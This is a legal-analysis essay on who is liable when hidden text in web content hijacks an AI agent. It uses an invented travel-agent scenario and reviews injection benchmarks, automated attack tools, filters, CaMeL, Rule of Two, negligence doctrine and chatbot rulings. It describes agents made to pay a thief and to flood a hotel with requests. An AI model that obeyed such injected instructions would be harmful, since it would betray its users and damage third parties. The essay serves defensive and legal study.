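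In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so about one attack in 480 worked. A lawyer could easily misuse that figure by claiming that one hostile page in 480 will hijack a customer's agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says of the previous model's results that such rates describe test environments and not the probability of a real breach.

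Resistance to familiar attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to withstand injection. Standard hand-written attacks failed outright, but an automated attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time. OpenAI's automated attacker found working injections against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found them in 13%. A deployer that hired a few people to attack its agent and relied on their failure would now have trouble presenting that as thorough testing.

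### When more training attacks gave a weaker defense

An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that a vendor would prove little about its care by counting the attacks it trained on. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against one model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

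The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three new kinds of attack. With one training method, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did what the attacker wanted in up to 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defense in two of the other three combinations of model and training method.

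He and colleagues think that the attack tools found a few tricks and kept rewording them, so the larger collection mostly contained more copies. Their measurements of how many distinct strategies each collection covered fit this explanation. The comparison is small, as Zorz (2026) shows in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The 47.5% and 27.5% figures represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, all of which simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model. In the other three comparisons, the gap was only one or two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection need not protect better, but it doesn't establish that one generally does harm.

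The same experiment shows that training an agent to resist hijacking can make it less useful. With no attack present, the other model, Llama-8B, completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after the training method that left it hardest to hijack. An agent can avoid obeying an attacker by giving up whenever a page contains anything that looks like an instruction, but few customers would pay for such an agent.

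That trade-off isn't inevitable. He and colleagues built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new strategies and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept revising their injections then succeeded in at most 10% of the test tasks on the three models tried, and Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%. If methods like this also work on larger models, a vendor will find it harder to defend a vulnerable model by arguing that a more secure one would have been useless.

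### Filters

A deployer can also add a filter, separate software that inspects what the agent reads or is about to do and blocks anything suspicious. The simplest filters look for known phrases, but David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Vendors' current safeguards use trained classifiers, which can be very effective. VentureBeat reported the browser results for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, as well as what happened when an attacker could keep trying against the earlier Opus 4.6.

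| Model and setting | What the figure measures | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Successful attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Successful attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% | Anthropic |
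| Fable 5.1, coding | Scenarios broken, with 200 attempts at each | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | Anthropic |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Within each row, the safeguards helped, but much less against an attacker with 200 attempts. Anthropic's earlier browser safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones brought it to 1.4%. A deployer that switched on a filter once and never updated it may have gained almost no protection.

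### Limiting what the agent can do

Training and filters both try to stop the model from following hidden instructions. Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow them and uses ordinary software to limit the damage. David C considers this approach more important and repeats a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's hotel review could not use the customer's card.

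CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies a similar idea in detail. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the web pages and emails but has no tools, and can only return pieces of information such as a price or a date. Text hidden in a page or email can therefore falsify a price but can't add a step to the plan. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break its rules.

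On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, which is a small loss for that much protection. But the design suits some tasks better than others. If the customer asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the plan has to depend on untrusted text. And if the plan already includes paying a hotel deposit, a hostile page could still supply the wrong account number, so the software would need a rule about which accounts the agent may pay.

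Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, is easier to apply. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three abilities in one session: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The travel agent has all three, since it reads strangers' reviews, holds the customer's card, and sends payments and requests. The company would have to remove one ability or have somebody approve the agent's actions. Meta offered this as a design guideline and not as a tested product, so how many fewer tasks the agent completes depends on what the designer gives up.

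The most common form of approval is a request for the user to confirm. OpenAI instructs Astra to pause for approval before certain purchases and messages, and tested these instructions in simulated workplaces with ambiguous tasks and confusing permissions. The instructions reduced the previous model's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The test didn't involve prompt injection. Results could be worse under an attack, because hidden text that takes over the model might also make it skip the request. A payment system that blocks transfers until the customer presses a button is safer because the model can't bypass it, although a customer who sees twenty such requests a day may stop reading them.

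### Two tests of carelessness

American courts judge a precaution partly by comparing its burden with the harm it would prevent. The best-known statement of the test is in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after the employee responsible for it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. When a precaution would remove only part of the risk, its burden should be compared with that part alone.

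Hand also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings that would have sent them into harbor. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held that these tugs should have had them. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

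For agents, industry custom could hurt a defendant more than it helps. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could find every travel company careless if they all let their agents pay strangers without asking the user. If most agents ask before paying, as OpenAI's do for many purchases, a company that removed this step to speed up bookings would fall below the custom. The defendant's best argument from the case is that radios were cheap and on sale, while a research design such as CaMeL might not count as available to a small business until somebody sells it in a usable form.

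### The travel company's sums

Suppose the company's agent loads 20 hostile pages a year and follows the injected instructions on 10% of them. Each successful attack costs the customer $4,000 and the hotel $90,000, or $94,000 in total. The expected loss is 20 × 0.10 × $94,000, or $188,000 a year.

Requiring customers to confirm payments and other outbound actions would prevent 90% of the loss, or $169,200 a year. The step costs $60,000 a year, including bookings that annoyed customers abandon, so omitting it is negligent. A new filter would cut the attacks' success rate from 10% to 8%, preventing 0.4 successful attacks and $37,600 in losses a year. The filter costs $50,000, more than it would save, so the company doesn't have to buy it.

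These results depend heavily on whose losses count. If the company counted only its own customers' losses, it would expect $8,000 a year in losses, and the confirmation step would cost $60,000 to prevent $7,200 of that, so a self-interested business would not install it. Nearly all of the benefit goes to hotels, much as the benefit of securing a home computer goes mostly to the targets of botnets. In a state where the economic loss rule bars the hotel's claim, the company would no doubt argue that the hotel's losses should be left out of the calculation.

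Which protections are reasonable also depends on scale. The confirmation step pays for itself once the company expects more than about 0.71 successful attacks a year, and the filter once it expects more than about 2.66. If 10% of attacks succeed, a company with no other protection would need the filter if its agent met 27 hostile pages a year, but not if it met 20. A large company may therefore have to buy protection that a small one can reasonably do without.

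One precaution can also make another unnecessary. If a better model cut the attack's success rate from 10% to 1%, it would save $169,200, as much as the confirmation step. With that model in place, confirmations would save only another $16,920, which is less than they cost. The company would be careless if it took neither precaution, but it wouldn't need to take both.

The hotel would probably complain about the lack of a simpler precaution, a limit on how many requests the agent can send to one website. If this cost $5,000 a year and stopped the floods, it would save $180,000. A claimant can choose which missing precaution to complain about, and this one is cheap, familiar and separate from any debate about language models. It also addresses a weakness of confirmations. A customer who approved one availability check might not realize that the agent was about to repeat it thousands of times,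 and the 90% figure assumes that the software would ask again.

These numbers are invented, and a court would have trouble finding real ones. Google published no count of malicious pages, and laboratory success rates for attacks don't show how often agents fail in use. Juries seldom do the arithmetic. Courts more often tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. The calculation still shows which facts matter, and the request limit would be worth its price even if the true risk were a small fraction of the assumed one.

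### Emerging standards

A judge who distrusts such estimates may look for a published standard. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first among risks to applications built on language models. Its advice includes giving the model only the privileges it needs and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. David C links the British advice to a baseline security standard for AI systems from ETSI, a European standards body.

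In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering information on how to secure AI agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for input and named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. According to Anthropic, the center also worked with Gray Swan on the injection benchmark.

None of this guidance is a statute, and a company isn't negligent merely because it departs from it. But courts commonly admit voluntary standards as evidence of what careful businesses do, and these recommendations agree on the main points. A travel company whose agent had unlimited payment rights and no approval step would have to explain why it ignored recommendations that cost little to follow. Compliance would likewise help a defendant, although under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could still require more.

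### Does an unfixable flaw excuse the defendant?

The travel company can build a serious defense on the evidence above. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and even the best models sometimes follow instructions in hidden text. If the company had chosen a resistant model, kept its filter up to date, limited the agent's requests and required confirmation of payments, and a thief still got through, the victim could hardly name anything else the company should have done. Making it pay anyway would be strict liability, which does not depend on a lack of care. The company could also argue that treating it as careless to give any agent a payment tool would in effect ban a product many people want, and that a legislature should make that decision.

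The hotel would blame the company for its earlier decision about what the model could do after reading a hostile review, even though the company couldn't guarantee that the model would ignore one. Similarly, a driver who knows they are prone to sudden seizures can't prevent one by watching the road more carefully, so the question is whether they should have been driving. The more firmly OpenAI and David C insist that the flaw is permanent, the more foreseeable the hijacking becomes, and the harder it is to justify giving the model broad permissions.

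The hotel has the stronger argument, at least on the facts of the example. The company can defend its use of an imperfect model by pointing out that nobody can make one perfectly resistant, but that doesn't excuse leaving out a request limit, which works whether or not the model resists the attack. The company's defense is strong only for the losses that remain after it has taken the precautions worth their cost.

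The hotel can't simply argue that agents are dangerous and that the company used one, because that would amount to strict liability. It has to identify a permission that was not worth the risk and show that a more restricted agent would have served customers nearly as well. CaMeL's results help, since 77% is close to 84%, but a court might reasonably doubt that simulated tasks show what travelers would accept. The company would also be in a much better position if its agent could spend at most $50 without approval than if it could send $4,000 to a stranger.

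The argument that prompt injection can't be fixed will probably weaken as models improve. A deployer that kept using GPT-5.6 Sol after Astra's release had a model about three times as likely as Astra to give way within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. If that gap becomes large enough, running an old model will start to look like running an unpatched server. But a newer model is not always safer. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known injections, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. A careful deployer would therefore have to read the test results before upgrading, which nobody expected Equifax to do before patching.

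## When is the business that deploys the agent liable?

A travel company that had taken every precaution worth its cost would have a good defense to a negligence claim, but it might still have to pay. Employers regularly pay for harm their employees cause on the job, even when the employers themselves were not careless. Whether a deployer is liable for a prompt-injected agent in the same way depends on how a court classifies the agent.

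### A hijacked machine or a deceived clerk

A court could treat the injected agent like a hijacked computer under the thief's control. The $4,000 payment and the flood of requests would then be the thief's acts. The travel company would be liable only for its own carelessness, such as letting the agent send unlimited requests. If the company had not been careless, the victims would have to find the thief or bear the loss themselves.

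A court could also compare the agent to a clerk whom a fraudster has deceived. Suppose a clerk who planned trips for the travel company mistook the passage in the hotel review for a booking notice and sent the deposit to the thief. The clerk would still have been doing the company's work, though badly, and the thief would not have taken the clerk over. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, American and English law make an employer liable for a tort, such as negligence, that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee well. In Germany, however, an employer can usually escape liability to an outsider by proving that it selected and supervised the employee with care.

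The choice matters most for losses that a careful deployer can't prevent. In the invented figures for the travel company, requiring customers to confirm payments and requests left an expected loss of $18,800 a year. If no further precaution were worth its cost, hotels and customers would bear that loss under the hijacked-machine view, and the company would bear it under the deceived-clerk view.

Even then, the company would not have to pay for everything its agent did. An employer is liable for an employee's tort, but a clerk who falls for a trick that would have fooled any careful person hasn't been negligent. A court would have to decide how a careful clerk would have reacted to the hidden text. This test would help victims, because agents fall for tricks that people don't. Few competent clerks would pay a deposit because a reviewer told them to, or check one hotel's rooms thousands of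 times. Deployers would therefore be liable in most cases of prompt injection.

One rule may not suit every case, because some prompt injections look like deception and others look more like hijacking. The travel agent seems deceived, since it treats the passage as a genuine instruction and uses its own abilities to carry it out. Rehberger's agents look more like hijacked machines, since they kept returning to a command server for new orders.

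### Authority, employment and tools

"Agent" has an older meaning in law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employee or a broker can be an agent in this sense.

A principal is bound by what a legal agent does with actual or apparent authority. Actual authority exists when the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the legal agent has permission. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act can also become bound by it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to adapt these rules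 to AI, so that a user's settings and permission toggles could be evidence of actual authority.

These rules mainly decide who is bound by a deal. If hidden text made the travel agent book an expensive suite at an innocent hotel, that hotel could argue that the company had presented the agent to the world as able to make bookings. Electronic contract laws would support the hotel's argument. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 automated transaction*, two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed. The thief could not claim apparent authority for the $4,000 payment, because the thief planted the instruction that caused it. In the travel example itself, the hotel made no deal with anyone, so the rules on authority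 do little to help its claim.

Scope of employment is the more important rule for harm to outsiders. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within that scope when they perform assigned work or do something else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct with no intent to serve the employer. A reader commenting on TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* gave the example of an employee who uses the company credit card to buy a car for personal use.

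Paying deposits and checking for rooms are ordinary work for a travel agent, so the company would struggle to call them independent conduct. It would have a better argument if the hidden text had made the agent attack a bank. Oddly, the company's liability would then depend on whether the attacker had disguised the injection as routine travel business. The employee's intent is also part of the test, and nobody knows how to assess intent in software.

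Courts have avoided the problem by refusing to treat software as a legal agent. Kleinberger (2011), an agency law textbook, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. A program can't consent to the relationship, own money or appear in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants sue a supplier of AI screening software as the employers' agent. The case is not really an exception, because the defendant was the supplier, not the software.

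Courts instead treat software as a tool of the business that uses it. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) traces this idea to cases such as *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), in which a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made. The court reasoned that a computer works only from the information and directions its programmers supply. A Canadian judge later wrote in *Century 21 v. Rogers* that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question", because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the computer.

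That reasoning does not quite cover an injected agent, because a stranger supplied some of its directions. The intention behind the $4,000 payment came from the thief's text, not from the travel company's programming. A court could still call the agent a tool, but it would need another reason to attribute the payment to the company.

The doctrine that software is a tool, which courts have used against businesses, also has limits. It prevents a business from blaming the software, but it doesn't make the business automatically liable for the harm the software does. The owner of a delivery van, for example, isn't negligent if the brakes fail without warning despite proper maintenance. Someone harmed by a hijacked agent would therefore still have to prove negligence, unless a court were willing to extend the rules on employees to something that isn't a person.

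### Businesses that blamed their chatbots

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame an AI system. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Moffatt sought a partial refund through British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

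The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

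This was still a negligence case. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was providing a service to a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision barely explains the second finding, which McCarthy Tétrault regrets in its article. Air Canada had submitted no information about how the chatbot worked, and might have done better by showing how the chatbot was trained and tested. In an email discussion among legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) thought the tribunal must be right that a business is responsible for what it tells customers, whatever technology it uses. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

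In May 2026, OLG Hamm, a German higher regional court, examined the same excuse in more detail. It ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the clinic's managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that an outside contractor had built it and trained it only on accurate material. The court held that the chatbot was merely a technical means the clinic used to communicate with patients, not a third party. It also held the clinic responsible for its contractor.

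The court relied heavily on the clinic's control over the answers. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which convinced the judges that it could have done so before launch. No equally simple filter stops hidden instructions, so this reasoning helps the hotel only with controls that exist, such as a limit on requests. The judges left open whether a business is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, which is the closest they came to addressing manipulation by an outsider.

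On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the statements that two local publishing companies had complained about in an AI search summary (LG München I, 2026). The summary appeared when someone searched for one of the companies together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's search box suggested. It stated that there were signs of fraud and connected the publishers with unrelated businesses, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

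The judges rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information. They treated the summary as Google's own statement because the system had organized the material in its own way and added claims that its sources did not contain, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. Google also argued that users knew they should check AI answers, but the judges found that being able to check a false statement does not excuse the person who made it. Google told The Decoder that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and said it would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

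*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) overstates the agreement among German courts when it describes them as converging on the principle that a company is now responsible for what its generative system produces. On June 1, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search content. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026), the Berlin judges thought users understood the text as a summary of other websites, for which the search company merely provided the technical framework. The Munich and Berlin cases involved different areas of law, but the judges plainly disagreed about whose words an AI summary contains. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may resolve some of the disagreement.

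### From false statements to hijacked actions

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the Canadian and Hamm cases suggest that courts are in effect imposing strict liability for what chatbots say on a company's own website. It found no similar American decision as of June 2026. Even if this interpretation is right, the cases concern chatbots' statements, and no outsider had tampered with any of the systems.

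In a case about a false statement, it matters who the audience thinks is speaking. Moffatt reasonably believed the chatbot because Air Canada had put it on its website. The hotel suffered a loss because it received more requests than its system could handle. It did not read or believe anything the travel agent produced, and its loss would have been the same whoever it thought was sending the requests.

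The remedies also differ. The German courts ordered businesses to stop making false statements, and the Munich court noted that such an order does not require fault. German law does normally require intent or negligence for damages when the parties have no contract. The Munich decision might help the hotel get an order to stop the flood, but it would not by itself entitle the hotel to $90,000 in damages.

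The Canadian tribunal's comparison with an ordinary web page is more useful. Suppose a hacker altered an airline's fare page and a customer relied on the false price. The airline would be responsible for its website, but the customer's negligence claim would depend on whether the airline had protected the page properly and corrected it promptly. If a chatbot is another part of the website, the same questions apply when hidden text makes it give a false answer. The phishing message that testers produced inside Bunq's banking app would be such a case. The customer would have good reason to trust a message from the bank's own assistant. The bank could not blame the assistant, but it could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care.

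### What California's AB 316 removes

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the ...". This rule covers the vendor and the travel company, and the word "used" is broad enough to cover the customer too.

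*When AI Agents Misbehave*, from the law firm Baker Botts, tells deployers that under the statute "you cannot argue that you lacked control over its decisions". This overstates the statute, which still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* is more accurate in calling the prohibition narrow but targeted.

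The bill's history supports the narrow reading. Technet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because a court might use it to exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remain available, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). An earlier analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), explained that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Both analyses acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defense the bill abolished.

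The travel company can therefore still argue in its defense that the thief caused the harm by taking over the agent. That is nearly the opposite of arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The company could claim that the crime was a superseding cause, or that the thief and perhaps the review website should bear part of the blame. Both analyses also mention "adversarial inputs" among the dangers of AI, so legislators had at least a general warning about manipulated systems when they preserved these defenses.

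The statute could still prevent the company from dividing responsibility between the thief and the agent. In the hidden passage, the thief told the agent to check availability repeatedly, but the agent worked out how to do it and how fast. The statute would bar the company from arguing that the thief had asked only for repeated checks and that the agent had turned them into a flood by itself. The company could use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen a flood, although the published demonstrations of hijacked agents would make that hard to believe.

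### Should a business answer for its agent as for an employee?

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their errors, and a contract that its human representative signed in its name would bind it. Schneier thinks excusing businesses when an AI does the same work would be a "massive handout" and would reward them for replacing people with software. He also asks why anyone would trust the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI plan to build if Visa won't take responsibility for purchases the customer doesn't want.

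The argument about incentives also applies when a stranger deliberately misleads the system, although Schneier's examples are all ordinary mistakes. If the travel company employed clerks, it would have to pay when they carelessly fell for a fraud. If it could replace them with an agent and pay only when managers had been careless, it would save the clerks' wages and also pass some of its losses on to hotels. Making the company pay for all the losses might not change which precautions it bought, because it would already have bought every one worth its cost. But it would have to decide whether the agent was still worth running after paying for the damage those precautions didn't prevent.

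The comparison with employees is a weaker guide to how deployers control their agents. An employer can train a clerk who fell for one fraud to recognize the next, but a small travel company whose agent is fooled can only report the failure to its vendor and wait. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify the problems with AI agents, including their discretion and doubtful loyalty, but finds that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that computer scientists have neglected questions of loyalty and of outsiders, which are central to agency law.

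A business with ten employees can fairly complain that it can't examine the model it rents, retrain it or test it against a determined attacker, and that it may learn of a change in the model only after the vendor has made it. In a reply to Schneier's argument on TidBITS, a reader whose company builds agents for customers called it too simple. If a rented Tesla drives off a bridge, the reader wrote, the renter will sue Hertz, but Hertz may then sue Tesla.

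This is a better argument for giving the deployer a claim against the vendor than for rejecting the hotel's claim. In the reader's example, the injured person sues the rental company first. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a deployer can ask its vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, but that vendors will try to disclaim liability and shift duties back to the deployer. A small business has little power to negotiate, so it may have to pay for a defect it had no way to find.

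A small company that can't inspect the model can still decide whether to use an agent and what to let it do. An employer can't inspect a clerk's mind either, and being unable to afford better recruitment doesn't excuse a small shop from vicarious liability. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that a liability system should take account of how much control the victim had, and contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI. A small hotel harmed by the company's agent is like the patient, because it didn't choose to run the agent. The company therefore has a weaker claim to sympathy than the hotel, even if neither could have repaired the model.

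### The hotel and the customer against the travel company

A court that followed existing authority would probably treat the agent as a tool and ask whether the company had been negligent. The hotel should therefore argue first that the company was negligent in not limiting requests, because the court can rule on that without deciding what an AI agent is. It could add vicarious liability as an alternative, in case the company proves that it was careful.

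Even if the company were liable for its agent as it would be for a clerk, the hotel would have to show that a clerk who did the same thing would have committed a tort against it. The economic loss rule protects careless clerks as well as careless companies, so in a state that applies the rule strictly, the hotel's negligence claim would fail under either theory.

Under the deceived-clerk view, a plaintiff might avoid that rule by suing for trespass to chattels, the claim eBay used against unwanted automated searches. This tort requires intentional interference with someone's property, but the defendant need not have wanted to cause damage. A deceived clerk who deliberately sent thousands of requests might meet that requirement, and the employer would then be liable for the clerk's tort. The company would answer that software cannot intend anything and that nobody at the company intended to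 send the requests. No court appears to have accepted such a claim, and a judge who regards the agent as a tool would probably reject it.

The customer has a stronger case because the travel company agreed to act for them. The company, unlike its software, is a legal person, so it can be the customer's legal agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a legal agent must stay within its actual authority and can be liable to the principal for losses caused by exceeding that authority. The customer asked for help planning a trip, which almost certainly did not authorize the company to send $4,000 to a stranger. The customer can make this argument without comparing software to a clerk, and may not have to identify a precaution the company failed to take.

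The company would reply that the customer supplied the card for paying deposits, and that this payment looked like a deposit. But actual authority depends on a reasonable reading of what the principal wanted, and the instruction to pay came from an anonymous reviewer. A human travel agency that sent a client's money to an account named in a review would struggle to defend its reading of the client's wishes.

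The company's contract may offer more protection. The terms might say that the company only supplies software and does not act on the customer's behalf, or limit what it owes if the agent makes a mistake. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms against Moffatt but never gave the tribunal a copy of them. In the United States, a company that produced its terms might succeed, depending on state law and how clearly it had presented them to the customer. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding its duty to serve consumers with reasonable care and skill, so a careless company could not use its terms to avoid liability to the customer.

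## When is the company that made the agent liable?

The travel company decided what its agent could do, but the vendor trained the model that followed instructions in a hotel review. Only the vendor could have made the model better at ignoring such instructions, and it probably also has more money. But it sold the same model to thousands of businesses, chose none of the agent's permissions and had no dealings with the hotel. Makers of routers and business software have faced similar complaints for years, because criminals exploit their mistakes and some of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from them.

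### Makers of insecure routers and software

The FTC has been much tougher on the makers of insecure devices than prosecutors have been on their owners. In 2016 the hardware company ASUS settled FTC charges that its routers had put hundreds of thousands of home networks at risk. Every router came with "admin" as both the user name and the password, the kind of default that Mirai exploited later that year. According to the FTC, the routers also had flaws in a feature that let customers reach a storage drive over the internet, and in February 2014 hackers got into more than 12,900 of those drives. The update tool often reported that a router's software was current when a newer version with critical fixes was available. ASUS agreed to set up a security program, submit to independent audits for 20 years and notify customers about updates. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled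 on the charges.

D-Link Systems, which sells routers and internet-connected cameras, fought the FTC's claims in court. The FTC alleged in January 2017 that D-Link had built fixed login details into its devices and failed to keep secret the private key used to validate software updates. On September 19, 2017, a federal court in California dismissed three of the six counts and gave the FTC a month to amend its complaint, according to Inside Privacy's *District Court Dismisses Multiple Counts in FTC's Complaint Against D-Link*. The dismissed counts included the only one that alleged unfairness.

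On unfairness, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* found that the FTC had alleged "a mere possibility of injury at best". The flaws had existed since 2011 and the FTC had investigated thoroughly, yet it did not identify a single customer whose data had been misused or whose camera had been hacked. The judge rejected D-Link's broader arguments that the FTC has no power over data security and must write rules before it sues. Three deception counts also survived. D-Link had relied on a notice telling readers to decide for themselves whether its security information was suitable, but the judge held that a disclaimer does not automatically excuse a deceptive statement. The case settled with no finding of liability, according to *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems* by the Cause of Action Institute, which had defended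 D-Link.

An AI vendor could cite the D-Link order against an unfairness case that rested only on laboratory tests. Zscaler's experiment with the fake license fee is stronger evidence than the FTC had against D-Link, because it showed models making a payment that a real criminal had asked for, but the money was not real. The vendor could no longer use this defense once a customer had lost $4,000.

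Private victims have also made progress against software makers, though only in early rulings. Progress Software makes MOVEit Transfer, a program that organizations use to exchange files. According to *Federal Court Says MOVEit Data Security Breach MDL Can Move Forward* (2025), by Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the victims, criminals used an SQL injection flaw in the program in 2023 to steal data from more than 2,500 organizations, affecting more than 67 million people. Many of those people had given their data to another organization and had no contract with Progress.

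On July 31, 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts let negligence and breach of contract claims against Progress go ahead in two test cases but dismissed some claims under state statutes, according to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025). People can sometimes enforce a contract that two others made for their benefit. As in the *Wyndham* decision, the court took the allegations as true. The lawyers then began gathering evidence, according to Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025).

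Snowflake, a company that stores other organizations' data, lost a similar motion to dismiss that October. Criminals had stolen data belonging to at least 165 of its customers, including the Los Angeles school district. A federal court in Montana allowed parents and students to pursue negligence and consumer protection claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). Like most of the MOVEit victims, the parents had dealt with the supplier's customer, in this case the school district, and not with the supplier itself.

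The travel company's user has the same relationship with the vendor and could cite both rulings. The rulings are less useful to the hotel. Progress and Snowflake knew their systems would hold personal data about people they had never met, whereas nobody entrusted the hotel's bookings to the vendor's model. SQL injection is also preventable, so the victims could name a specific step Progress should have taken.

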